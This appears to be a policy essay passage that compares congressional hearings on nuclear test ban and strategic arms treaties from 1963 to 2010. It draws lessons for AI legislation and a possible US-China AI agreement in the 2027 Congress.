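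A new committee should probably hold most of its hearings in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (2026), Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy blame Schumer's closed forums of 2023 for part of the failure to pass AI laws. They argue that the press and public had little chance to understand the proposals or why Congress needed them. They are right that a private discussion leaves no record for drafters of a later bill to use. But Blumenthal and Hawley held public hearings that same year, and their framework failed too, so secrecy can't be the main explanation.

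### What changes in January 2027

Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair Senate Commerce, has proposed federal safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Schumer's office has promised an "ambitious AI agenda". Lieu, who has joined the House Democratic leadership as caucus chair, wants his kill switch bill to pass before January so that he does not have to reintroduce it.

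Investigations can start sooner than legislation, because they need neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. Senior House Democrats have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies can ignore that request now, but from January committee chairs can subpoena records of incidents they know about. A general duty to report new incidents would still require a law. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists many other subjects that members want to investigate, including Nvidia's exports, Google's dealings with schools and the Homeland Security Department's technology contractors. All of these will compete for committees' time, as will the Iran war and the cost of living.

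The House will also decide in January whether to renew its select committee on China. If it does, Khanna could chair the committee and hold official hearings on a treaty. In Diermeier and Feddersen's terms, though, a hearing on AI risk will do a Democratic chair less political harm than it did Hawley, so Republicans may learn less from the fact that it took place. Khanna would have a better chance of persuading them with a Republican co-sponsor or a witness they had chosen.

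The leading proposals for the new Congress, according to AP, are federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of advanced models, incident reporting, transparency rules and, for some members, kill switches. An agreement with China is not among them, but laws on evaluation and reporting would give the government some of the access to American laboratories that it would need to carry one out.

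## Nuclear test bans: the hearings of 1963 and 1999

In September 1963 the Senate voted 80–19 for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In October 1999 it rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which would also ban them underground, by a vote of 48–51. In both cases the president wanted the treaty, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, supported it with conditions. But senators spent far longer on hearings in 1963, so comparing the two cases provides limited evidence of how much hearings matter.

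### Fallout and detection

Congress first examined nuclear tests at length as a health problem. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Three years later the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held two weeks of hearings on fallout, the radioactive debris from open-air tests. Holifield (1957), who chaired the subcommittee in charge, wrote in *The Nature of Radioactive Fallout and Its Effects on Man* that sound national policy required a better understanding of the problem. The printed hearings (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, *The nature of radioactive fallout and its effects on man*, 1957) run to 2,216 pages. In the Senate, Hubert Humphrey chaired a disarmament subcommittee that regularly heard supporters of a test ban.

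In 1960 the Joint Committee also publicised the main technical objection by releasing a pessimistic summary of testimony on whether anyone could police a ban on underground tests. The Eisenhower administration kept to its existing proposal, which already excluded underground explosions too weak for seismographs to identify reliably.

The 1963 treaty bans the tests that spread most fallout and permits the ones that are hard to detect. Those terms fit both sets of hearings, but the hearings deserve little credit for them. Moscow would accept only two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted more, according to the Arms Control Association. The negotiators removed the need for inspectors by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, and then finished in 12 days.

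### The four safeguards

In June 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that a broader ban without adequate on-site checks and an exemption for tests too small to detect would be incompatible with national security (*Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara*, 1963). President Kennedy therefore needed their support for the narrower treaty before they testified.

In a statement dated August 12, 1963, the day the hearings opened, the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the conditions they used to judge the treaty (*JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*). The Soviet Union must not gain a lasting advantage in any important kind of nuclear weapon, successful cheating must not seriously upset the military balance, and the United States must be able to withdraw easily. If the treaty failed either of the first two conditions, it had to bring compensating benefits elsewhere.

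The Joint Chiefs acknowledged that the 1963 treaty would leave the Soviets with some advantages. The United States would be unable to overtake the probable Soviet lead in very large weapons, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. The Chiefs worried less about cheating. They thought American sensors and intelligence would probably detect secret tests in the air or under water, and that any Soviet progress from such tests would be relatively minor. The possible diplomatic benefits persuaded them to support the treaty, which might widen the split between Moscow and Beijing and slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

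Their most serious worry was that "euphoria" would make the West neglect its defenses. They asked for four safeguards, all of which the United States could carry out by itself:

- an aggressive, continuing program of underground tests;
- modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists;
- the facilities to resume tests in the atmosphere promptly;
- better means of detecting violations and following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

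### Eleven days in August

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee took testimony on 11 days between August 12 and 27, with members of the Armed Services Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy taking part. The printed record, *Nuclear test ban treaty* (1963), is 1,028 pages long. An Armed Services subcommittee under John Stennis, a Democrat who doubted the treaty, had been holding its own hearings since May.

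Defense Secretary Robert McNamara testified on August 13. *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today* reports him saying that American nuclear forces were "manifestly superior" to Soviet ones, that the treaty would preserve this lead, and that the Chiefs fully agreed with the decision to seek it. McNamara overstated the Chiefs' agreement. Senators asked each service chief whether he would have supported the treaty if American negotiators had not already initialed it. Time's *Defense* reported that Curtis LeMay of the Air Force replied, "I would think that I would have been against it." He was willing to go along with the treaty now that the negotiators had initialed it.

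General Thomas Power, who commanded the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, told Stennis's subcommittee in a closed session that the treaty was not in the country's best interests. He doubted that the United States would keep its nuclear superiority. McNamara had not known that Power would testify. Senators learned from Power's testimony that the military was less united than the Chiefs' statement suggested.

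Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, was the best-known opponent of the treaty. He argued that without atmospheric tests the United States could not perfect a missile defense, which might decide whether the nation survived. He also admitted that a working system would probably cost $50 billion. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's research director and a former head of the Livermore weapons laboratory, disagreed, as did the Joint Chiefs, who thought both countries could build missile defenses under the treaty, though less effective ones.

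Most senators could not judge that dispute for themselves. Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, asked the chemist Willard Libby how he would decide as a senator when scientists and generals contradicted one another. Libby said Kuchel would have to make up his own mind, and Kuchel answered, "You can give me my toga back."

Senators in that position could still consider who supported and who opposed the treaty, and J. William Fulbright, the Foreign Relations chairman, made that argument on the Senate floor. He said that every witness before his committee except Teller thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks (U.S. Senate, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1963). He seems to have undercounted the opponents, since Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had also testified against it.

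### Kennedy's letter and the vote

The committee approved the treaty 16–1, but Time reported that several senators who voted for it reserved the right to change their minds. On September 9 the Senate's two party leaders, Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, asked Kennedy to put his assurances in writing.

Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views*, made eight promises. Four of them covered the Chiefs' safeguards. The other four dealt with worries that senators or witnesses had raised:

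- The treaty would not limit the president's power to use nuclear weapons in war, a point former President Eisenhower had asked the committee to settle.
- The United States would respond if anyone used Cuba to get around the treaty.
- East Germany's signature would not mean that Washington recognised it as a state.
- Research on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, would continue underground.

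Kennedy's letter let senators claim concessions without changing the text Moscow had agreed to. The Senate then refused to attach reservations. John Tower of Texas proposed delaying the treaty until the parties added on-site inspections, but lost 16–76, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*. *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the Senate consented to the treaty on September 24 by 80 votes to 19.

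Medalia (2009), in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a Congressional Research Service study, credits the letter with helping to win over Dirksen, and through him the Senate. That may overstate its effect. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so it would have failed only if 15 supporters had switched. *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963), published in the Democrat and Chronicle on August 18, more than three weeks before the letter, already predicted overwhelming approval. It also reported that even some undecided senators thought the administration's witnesses had made a strong case, which is fairly direct evidence that the testimony helped.

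Until 1992, the United States kept its promise to continue underground tests, which a Pentagon official told senators in 1971 had made its newest missiles far more effective. In 1976 President Ford weakened another promise, to be ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, by requiring only a "basic capability". Congress barred spending even on that in 1993.

### Two years of delay, three days of hearings

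President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, would not move it forward. He wanted the Senate to deal first with two other agreements that he expected it to reject, the Kyoto climate protocol and changes to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defenses. A July 1999 letter to Democratic senators, published in a collection of statements by the State Department's International Information Programs office, accused the administration of holding the ABM Treaty "hostage" by not letting the Senate vote on it.

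During the delay, a Senate Governmental Affairs subcommittee held hearings that covered the treaty in 1997 and 1998. The committee published the later one as *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, sent written questions to the directors of the Livermore and Los Alamos laboratories, who replied in September 1997. Kyl went on to organise the opposition, and by later accounts he had more than the 34 votes needed to block the treaty before most senators knew a vote was coming.

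Democrats spent the summer of 1999 demanding hearings and a vote. At the end of September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within about two weeks, and they accepted. The committees had to fit their hearings into the first full week of October:

| Date | Committee | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| October 5 | Armed Services, closed | Energy Department and intelligence officials |
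| October 6 | Armed Services, open and closed | Defense Secretary William Cohen; General Henry Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs; James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary; General John Shalikashvili, Shelton's predecessor |
| October 7 | Armed Services | Energy Secretary Bill Richardson and the directors of the three weapons laboratories |
| October 7 | Foreign Relations | Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, former defense secretary Caspar Weinberger and others |

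Both committees met on the morning of October 7, so nobody could attend all of the testimony. Helms opened his session by calling it the committee's final hearing on the treaty, according to Roll Call.

### Weapons without tests

The 1963 treaty allowed underground testing to continue, but the CTBT would have ended explosive tests permanently. The laboratory directors therefore faced a new question, which was how to tell whether aging warheads still worked without exploding them. The Energy Department offered the Stockpile Stewardship Program, in which scientists use supercomputers, powerful lasers and laboratory experiments to make that judgment. *Stockpile Stewardship Tests Weapons By Computer, Not Explosions* (Ellis, 1999) reports that one scientist compared the program to regular medical checkups.

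The directors thought the program would probably succeed if Congress fully funded it, but they would not guarantee it. Some of its most important tools were years from completion. Their answer was reasonable for scientists, but it didn't help the treaty, because opponents could quote their doubts while supporters quoted their confidence. One Republican senator cited a newspaper headline reporting experts' view that a test ban could impair the safety of nuclear arms.

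Cohen had the same difficulty with verification. He told senators that a ban would deny new nuclear powers confidence in their weapon designs, but acknowledged that the United States could not detect every test a country tried to hide. Kay Bailey Hutchison, a Texas Republican, quoted this admission in a Senate floor speech as a reason to vote against the treaty.

The safeguards also returned in 1999, when Shelton told the Armed Services Committee that the Chiefs supported the treaty with a package of six. Joe Biden, then a senator, proposed an amendment to write them into the resolution of ratification. He pointed out that conditions in the resolution would bind later presidents, which Clinton's promises could not do. Helms replied that Republicans had no problem with the safeguards, and the Senate adopted them without objection, but it rejected the treaty on October 13. The safeguards seem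 to have won few or no votes for the treaty, although such measures had helped to win votes in 1963.

### Why the outcomes differed

Military endorsement alone can't explain the difference, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported both treaties. But retired officials carried more weight in 1999. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1999) lists letters against the CTBT from six former defense secretaries and Henry Kissinger. A Republican who voted no could cite these former officials against the serving Chiefs.

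Some evidence suggests that **time for hearings** mattered. Robert Byrd, a Democrat, voted "present" in 1999 to protest the rush, and 62 senators from both parties had asked to postpone the vote. But most of the Republicans among them wanted to avoid a damaging defeat and did not support the treaty, which fell at least 18 votes short. Longer hearings might well have led to no vote at all, but they seem less likely to have led to approval.

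Verification was a bigger obstacle for the CTBT than for the 1963 treaty, and testimony could not have removed it. The negotiators of 1963 had avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests. The CTBT's negotiators tried to solve it with a worldwide network of sensors and a right to request inspections, which would still have missed some small explosions. In 1990 the Senate voted unanimously for two treaties limiting the size of underground tests, after waiting more than a decade until American negotiators obtained stronger checks. The vote suggests that better verification can win support, but those treaties still permitted explosions of up to 150 kilotons, so undetected small tests were not an issue.

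Party conflict changed most visibly. In 1963, 25 of 33 Republicans voted for a Democratic president's treaty, and 11 Democrats, including Stennis, opposed it. In 1999, only 4 of 54 Republicans voted yes, eight months after the Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial. Some Republicans also distrusted the offer to postpone the vote, because Clinton could campaign on the treaty in the 2000 election. *Text* (1999), International Information Programs' introduction to Albright's testimony, noted that some Democrats thought they could use a defeat against Republicans.

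These two cases cannot show whether verification or party control decided the outcome, because the CTBT was both harder to verify and before a more hostile Senate. A Democratic Senate might have approved it, or a Republican one might have accepted another limited ban. The 1999 defeat does show that neither the Chiefs' support nor safeguards that everyone accepted were enough to pass a treaty. The hearings were probably not the main cause of that defeat, since Kyl had lined up his votes before the October witnesses spoke. In 1963, testimony could influence more votes because many senators were still undecided.

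### Testing policy after the defeat

The United States did not resume nuclear tests after the Senate's vote. Congress had stopped them in 1992 with a nine-month moratorium in a spending law that President George H. W. Bush signed, and later presidents continued the moratorium. Congress also kept funding stockpile stewardship without the treaty. Medalia counts $68.9 billion in appropriations from 1996 to 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but the Senate has not voted on the CTBT again, and the treaty has not entered into force.

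In October 2025 President Trump ordered nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) noted in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. Losey (2025) reported in *Experts* that experts warned full tests would lead other countries to test too, giving them a chance to catch up with American knowledge.

At a Foreign Relations hearing on March 24, 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's arms control chief, said the administration had not decided what a testing program would look like. Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026) reports that he did not rule out underground explosions. He repeated the American accusation that Russia and China had conducted secret tests, which both countries deny, and said this put the United States at an intolerable disadvantage.

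The 1999 dispute over hidden tests continues. In February, DiNanno accused China of conducting a test on June 22, 2020, and muffling it by "decoupling", or setting off the bomb in a space that weakens the shock reaching the surrounding rock. The CTBT's monitoring organisation said it had detected no explosion that day, and American intelligence analysts disagreed among themselves, according to Sama News' *ترامب يدرس استئناف التجارب النووية الأمريكية*, a summary of a New York Times report. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise such tests (Trevithick (2026), *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*). Better detection would answer one of the senators' main objections in 1999, but DiNanno's charges have so far been used to argue for American tests.

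## Strategic arms treaties: what the Senate obtained through hearings, 1972 to 2010

The main question about the test bans was how many senators would vote for them. Agreements on long-range nuclear weapons came in a series, so senators could also use the hearings on one agreement to influence the next, or return to earlier hearings to settle what a treaty meant. Between 1972 and 2010, they gave one president instructions, delayed a treaty until events ended its chance of approval, stopped another president from reinterpreting a treaty, and obtained money for weapons.

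### SALT I and the demand for equal numbers

In May 1972 Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty, on missile defenses, to the Senate. The SALT I Interim Agreement, which froze the number of offensive missile launchers, went to both chambers of Congress for approval by statute.

The freeze left the Soviet Union ahead in launchers, with 2,130 to the United States' 1,710, according to a press commentary reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972). Officials told congressional committees that American leads in multiple warheads, long-range bombers, overseas bases and technology made up for the difference. Henry Jackson, a Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, doubted that those leads would last, saying, "You cannot freeze technology."

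Van Cleave (1972), a professor who had helped plan the American side of the talks, testified to the Armed Services Committee on July 25. The record lists only two senators as present, the chairman John Stennis and Jackson, whose aide Richard Perle was also there. Jackson mattered more, because he soon proposed an amendment to the resolution approving the Interim Agreement. The amendment called for the president to seek a future treaty that would not hold American intercontinental forces to lower levels than Soviet ones. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 in September. According to *The Aftermath of SALT*, a magazine article on the agreements, Congress also committed itself to vigorous weapons research.

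Nixon could legally have ignored a request for equal numbers of missiles and bombers, but equality became a principal American objective when the SALT II talks began, according to a history available from the Aerospace Corporation (2021). In November 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok that each side could have 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads that strike separate targets, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*.

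Jackson deserves only part of the credit for this, because the White House backed his amendment and Nixon worked on it personally. The Nixon Presidential Materials Staff's *Tape Subject Log* shows that on September 18 Nixon spent nine minutes with Jackson on subjects including the next round of SALT and the members who would settle the final text of the resolution. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, cared more about having a deal before the 1972 election than about its details, according to *Negotiating from Weakness, 1969–1975*, a chapter in a biography of the negotiator Paul Nitze. A promise about the next treaty was a small concession in return for securing this one. Equality was not a new idea either, since the resolution that Nixon signed, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 92-448* (1972), quotes a declaration from the Moscow summit that already accepted the "principle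 of equality" between the two countries.

Still, that phrase could mean many things, and the Soviet Union wanted to count American aircraft based near its territory. Jackson's amendment turned the phrase into a specific standard that a president would have to meet to win Senate approval. Counting bombers, which the Interim Agreement had left out, made equal totals easier to reach.

Those totals did not satisfy Jackson. The Soviets had bigger missiles, so critics turned to throw-weight, the total weight of warheads and equipment that a missile can carry. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's published SALT II documents calls Jackson a "constant thorn" in the side of the White House. In 1979 he was a leading opponent of the SALT II treaty, even though it contained the equality he had asked for.

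### SALT II: six months of scrutiny

President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II on June 18, 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. At the first Foreign Relations hearings, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance warned senators against trying to improve the treaty, saying that after seven years of talks they could not realistically expect to "shift the bargain more in our favour" (NZPA-Reuter, *S.A.L.T. push in Senate*).

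Liberals and conservatives both attacked the treaty. Officials told those who wanted deeper cuts that Moscow had refused, according to *Soviets rejected bigger cuts, say treaty advocates*, another news report from the hearings. John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat, was more worried about verification, partly because the United States had lost listening posts that monitored Soviet missile tests after the revolution in Iran. The administration feared "killer amendments" that would force it to reopen the negotiations. Guidry's *SALT Survives Tough Test, Picks Up Support of Byrd* reported that the committee rejected Glenn's changes and that Robert Byrd, the Senate majority leader, endorsed the treaty.

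On November 9 the committee approved SALT II by nine votes to six. This was a poor result for the administration, because the same 60 percent majority in the full Senate would have fallen short of the two thirds the treaty needed.

The long review also gave senators who wanted more military spending time to bargain for it. In December Carter announced a five-year plan to raise the defense budget by nearly 5 percent a year above inflation. Nineteen senators praised the administration's statements on the plan in a letter that also listed their concerns about SALT II. Carter (1979) replied in *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* that committees had already examined those concerns in depth. But the Soviet buildup and the seizure of American hostages in Tehran were also strong reasons to spend more, and Carter might have done so even if he had not needed Senate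 votes for the treaty.

The Armed Services Committee was more hostile to SALT II. In *Edward L. Rowny*, an oral history by the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, Rowny recalls that the committee listed in a report more than a dozen serious errors to correct before its members would vote for the treaty. He thought it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water" for months. Rowny had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks and retired to oppose the treaty, so his count may be too pessimistic.

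Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December 1979. On January 3, 1980, President Carter asked Senate Majority Leader Robert Byrd to delay the floor debate on SALT II because the invasion had made considering the treaty "inappropriate at this time", according to the White House's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty* (1980).

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan ended any chance of approval that winter, but the treaty was already in trouble. *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year*, a press report from late 1979, describes Byrd's dismay that the debate would run into the presidential primaries. It attributes the delay to a tax bill and the Armed Services Committee's wish to study military spending plans. An argument in September over a Soviet brigade in Cuba had already delayed the debate by several weeks. The hearings therefore contributed to the treaty's failure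 mainly by taking time, during which several crises made voting for it politically riskier. Even a vote before the invasion would probably have failed if Rowny was even roughly right about the count.

SALT II never took effect, but its limits became a political commitment. Although Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, he observed the limits for about five years before deliberately exceeding them. *The Treaty Power*, a 1989 article by Senator Joe Biden and Foreign Relations Committee aide John Ritch, says that decision ended all limits then in place on long-range nuclear weapons.

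### Senators at the Geneva talks

SALT II was the third arms control agreement in six years to stall in the Senate, after two treaties limiting underground nuclear explosions. Senate leaders said this was partly because most senators began to study a treaty only after negotiators had finished it.

*Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), from Bob Dole's Senate office, reports that the Senate unanimously passed a resolution to create the Arms Control Observer Group on January 3, 1985, and that Senate leaders named its members the next day. Dole, the Republican majority leader, and Byrd, by then the minority leader, joined ten other senators in the group. It held regular closed briefings in Washington and could visit the talks, question American negotiators and meet Soviet delegates informally. In March its members attended the opening of new arms talks in Geneva.

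The arrangement let senators object while negotiators could still change the text. Senators could also explain to colleagues why negotiators had accepted a compromise, perhaps more convincingly than a witness with a position to defend. But like other closed briefings, it had the drawback of leaving no public record.

The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* gives the group some credit for the large majorities by which the Senate approved two treaties. The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, passed 93–5 in 1988, and START I passed 93–6 in 1992. The article says every original member of the group voted for the INF Treaty, but one of them, Malcolm Wallop of Wyoming, voted against it. The article concedes that both parties already thought arms control was vital in those years. Republicans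 also had less reason to distrust treaties that Reagan and George H. W. Bush had negotiated.

### What the ABM Treaty banned

By the time the INF Treaty reached the Senate, senators and the Reagan administration had been arguing for two years about the 1972 ABM Treaty, which banned the development, testing and deployment of missile defenses based in space, at sea, in the air or on mobile launchers. In March 1983 Reagan proposed a defense that would make nuclear weapons obsolete. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative or "Star Wars", included research on weapons in space.

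On October 6, 1985, Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not prohibit developing and testing systems that used new technologies. An agreed statement attached to the treaty had mentioned defenses based on "other physical principles", such as lasers. The traditional, narrow reading allowed a country to develop and test a laser defense only if it was fixed and on land, while the new, broad reading also allowed testing in space. Both readings required further agreement before deployment.

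Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, argued that the negotiating record, a mass of classified American memoranda, showed that the Soviets had never accepted the narrow reading. He also claimed that the administration's 1972 testimony supported the broad reading.

Anyone could check the second claim against the published hearings. In 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told Barry Goldwater, in reply to a written question about lasers, that the treaty prohibited developing, testing or deploying missile defenses in space but allowed basic research. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, had objected that it would stop the testing of lasers in space.

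Sam Nunn, who became chairman of the Armed Services Committee in January 1987, studied this record and published his findings that March. He concluded "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the Senate had understood the treaty as a ban on such development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. He also accused Sofaer of leaving out important testimony.

The Foreign Relations and Judiciary committees then held joint hearings. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the ABM talks, defended the narrow reading, as did other former negotiators. Sofaer blamed errors in his 1985 account of the Senate proceedings on young lawyers in his office and told Biden that "mistakes like this do happen".

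The administration still had supporters. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Accords Are No Bar to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative* argued that the negotiators' 1972 testimony favored the broad reading. McConnell, in *ABM Treaty Interpretation*, told the Senate that the Foreign Relations Committee was sharply divided, and introduced a report by its Republican staff. In May 1987 Sofaer finished a new study of about 300 pages. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*, he found the treaty ambiguous and said officials had misled the Senate in 1972 about its meaning. That partly conceded Nunn's point, because officials could have misled senators this way only by presenting the narrow reading.

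### Why an official's testimony can bind a later president

Sofaer now needed to show that what officials had told the Senate did not matter. He testified that the Senate consents to the treaty as made, "irrespective of the explanations" it received, and Biden asked him to repeat the statement.

The White House later argued, more carefully, that a president had to follow an interpretation only if the Senate had generally understood it, clearly intended it and relied on it when giving consent. Biden and Ritch answer that nobody could prove all three about a hundred senators unless the Senate had written the interpretation into a formal condition. Senators rarely write conditions on points nobody disputes, so a later president would be freest to reinterpret the parts of a treaty on which everyone had agreed.

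The committee's own theory treats executive testimony much as courts have often treated the legislative history of a statute:

1. The president may ratify only the treaty to which the Senate consented.
2. The Senate consents to the text as it understands it, and the president's officials explain that text.
3. If they consistently say that a clause has a certain meaning and the Senate does not object, it has accepted that meaning.
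4. A president who later adopts a different meaning is carrying out a treaty that the Senate never approved.

This means that even a routine exchange at a hearing can matter, but only if the witness speaks for the president. A retired negotiator or a professor can persuade senators but cannot settle a treaty's meaning in this way. An official's prediction or description of policy doesn't settle it either, because neither concerns what the text requires. If officials contradict one another, the Senate may have reached no common understanding.

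Sofaer's supporters objected, fairly, that Moscow had never agreed to be bound by American testimony, so the United States could be held to a stricter version of a treaty than the Soviet Union. The committee thought that such cases would be rare if officials described treaties accurately, and that the president could renegotiate or withdraw if one arose. The problem did not arise in this dispute, because the Soviet Union also accepted the narrow reading.

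### The condition on the INF Treaty

Biden wrote a condition into the Senate's consent to the INF Treaty that required the United States to interpret the treaty as the president and the Senate both understood it at the time of consent. The evidence of that shared understanding was first the treaty's text and the resolution of ratification, and second the executive's authoritative statements to the Senate about the text's meaning and legal effect. A president could adopt a different interpretation only with the Senate's consent or a new statute.

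The Foreign Relations Committee approved the condition 12–7. With Reagan about to meet the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow, William Cohen, a Maine Republican who opposed the broad reading, offered an addition under which ordinary American law would govern where there had been no common understanding. This helped other Republicans support the condition. The Senate adopted it 72–27 on May 26, 1988, and the next day voted 67–30 against inserting Sofaer's three tests.

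The dispute also made approving the treaty much more work. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), senators sent the administration hundreds of questions and demanded the entire negotiating record. To settle one of Nunn's concerns, American negotiators returned to Geneva for a long session with irritated Soviet officials. Biden and Ritch argue that without the condition, senators would have wanted a separate one for each important answer they had received.

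Reagan wrote to the Senate in June that a condition could not alter the Constitution's division of powers. Nunn called the letter "entertaining but irrelevant". Legally the condition covered only the INF Treaty, but the Senate worded its rule as a constitutional principle and has restated that principle in later resolutions of ratification.

Factors other than the hearings contributed to this outcome. American allies had opposed the broad reading almost at once. Secretary of State George Shultz responded in October 1985 by promising that the program would stay within the narrow reading for the time being, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit*. In a memorandum that month, Nitze (1985) advised reassuring both Congress and the allies. This first restraint came before the hearings that refuted Sofaer, and many of the weapons were years from a test in any case. The Democrats'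 victory in the 1986 Senate elections also mattered because it put Nunn in a position to fight the administration.

But Shultz's promise was a policy that Reagan could drop. Through the defense authorization act passed in late 1987, Nunn and Carl Levin of Michigan got Congress to block tests that only the broad reading would allow. The 1972 testimony probably made that easier, because it gave senators who were unsure about missile defense a separate reason to vote against the administration. The hearing record mattered more here than in the other three cases. Biden and Ritch are hardly neutral judges of the condition they wrote, but Nixon, who had signed the ABM Treaty, supported them on the main point. In 1988 he said that a treaty meant whatever officials had presented to the Senate, and that they had presented the narrow interpretation.

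President Clinton formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in 1993. The Senate's victory over interpretation did not prevent presidents from withdrawing from treaties. The executive branch withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*.

### New START and its price

Barack Obama and Russian president Dmitry Medvedev signed New START on April 8, 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with 18 on-site inspections a year.

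Obama's officials had started briefing senators in 2009 through the National Security Working Group, the successor to the Observer Group. About half of those invited came to its meetings. Levin said the meetings let senators give advice early and deal with problems before the treaty reached the floor. Jon Kyl of Arizona, who had organised the opposition to the test ban in 1999, also took part. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Kyl came to find weaknesses and attack them in front of his colleagues. Only two senators travelled to observe the talks. Four of the 13 Republicans who voted for New START belonged to the group. Early access evidently does not produce agreement when an influential member wants the treaty to fail.

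The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's printed testimony, *The New START Treaty* (2010), covers nine days of hearings between April and July, and the Armed Services Committee's *The New START and the Implications for National Security* (2010) covers five. Republicans had two main worries about the treaty.

Missile defense was one issue in the New START hearings. The treaty's preamble recognized a connection between offensive and defensive weapons, and Russia had suggested in a statement that it might withdraw if American defenses became a threat. James Miller of the Pentagon and General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Missile Defense Agency, told senators that neither the preamble nor an American statement on missile defense bound the United States. Under the principle in Biden's condition, that testimony had legal weight at home because it concerned what the text required. Defense Secretary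 Robert Gates testified that the country was not trying to build a defense against Russia's whole arsenal, which would be destabilizing and "unbelievably expensive", but he was describing policy, which a later president could change.

Senators also submitted written questions. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, replied that New START's limits would leave a "sufficiently robust and flexible deterrent force". The committee quoted this answer in its report, also titled *The New START Treaty* (2010).

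The second worry was the age of American warheads and of the laboratories and factories that maintained them. On July 15 the directors of the three weapons laboratories testified to both committees. They welcomed the administration's proposed budget increase but wanted the funding to continue for many years. In November the administration added about $4 billion to its five-year plan and raised its ten-year figure to about $85 billion.

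*The New START Treaty* (Woolf, 2010) reports that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the resolution of ratification 14–4 on September 16, 2010, with ten conditions, three understandings and 13 declarations. Some dealt with missile defense and the weapons budget. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* also required a report on plans for long-range missiles with conventional warheads. Like Kennedy's safeguards in 1963, these commitments did not need Moscow's agreement.

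The final bargaining took place by letter. On December 16 a group of senators told Obama that they supported the treaty and full funding for modernization, and asked him to include the money in future budget requests. A senator introduced their letter, which appears in the Congressional Record (2010), by saying that Obama had agreed. Obama also wrote to Senate leaders that he would support all four planned phases of missile defense in Europe. On December 22 the Senate approved New START, 71–26. The treaty needed 65 of the 97 votes cast. All 58 Democrats and independents voted yes, so at least seven Republicans had to join them.

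Kyl voted no after pressing for the modernization money for months, so the White House had made concessions to him without winning his vote. That fits an explanation based on presidential bargaining better than one based on hearings. The bargaining was also urgent because the next Senate would have five fewer Democrats.

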